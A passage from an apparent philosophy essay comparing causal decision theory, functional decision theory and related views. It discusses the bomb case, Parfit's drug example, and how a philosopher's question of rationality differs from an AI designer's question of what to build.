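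| Greene | Decision theories | The act is rational if a successful theory recommends it |
| FDT | Outputs of a decision function | The act is rational if it is the best output |
| MacAskill and Schwarz | Acts, given what the agent now knows | Directly |
| The designer of an AI | Agents to be built | She may not need one |

Some of the dispute is verbal. A philosopher may ask what makes a decision rational, while a designer asks what to build. Both can call their answer a "decision theory", and the answers don't conflict. Causal theorists and defenders of FDT can agree to build an AI that takes one box if predictors will examine it. Christiano thinks their disagreement is mostly about which question decision theory should answer.

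Separating the questions does not remove the disagreement about the bomb. MacAskill thinks the agent should pay the $100, and FDT implies that she should not, which are conflicting answers to the same question about the same act. Someone who believes there are no facts about what people ought to do could deny that either answer is correct, but would also have to give up Pettigrew's argument, which depends on the assumption that some options really are impermissible.

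The substantive question is why the fact that a rule is worth adopting should affect what it is rational to do now. The general principle that acts are rational if they follow from good rules looks too strong. The man in Parfit's example was right to take the drug, but that did not make it rational for him to tell a robber to kill his children.

The post *How to not do decision theory backwards* proposes that reasons for an act are considerations about the decision situation that make the act worth choosing, and that an intuition about the verdict is not one of them. By this standard, the feeling that choosing the bomb is absurd doesn't count as a further reason against choosing it. The merits of a rule likewise count only if they are also features of the agent's situation.

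Defenders of FDT can say that they are, because in their view the agent's present choice settles the output of a function that the predictor has also computed, so what that output leads to matters now. Causal theorists deny that the agent's choice settles anything about a prediction already made. Neither answer helps with the investor, because nobody is predicting her choice. If she should pick the safe investment because she would once have told her stockbroker to pick it, that claim needs a different justification.
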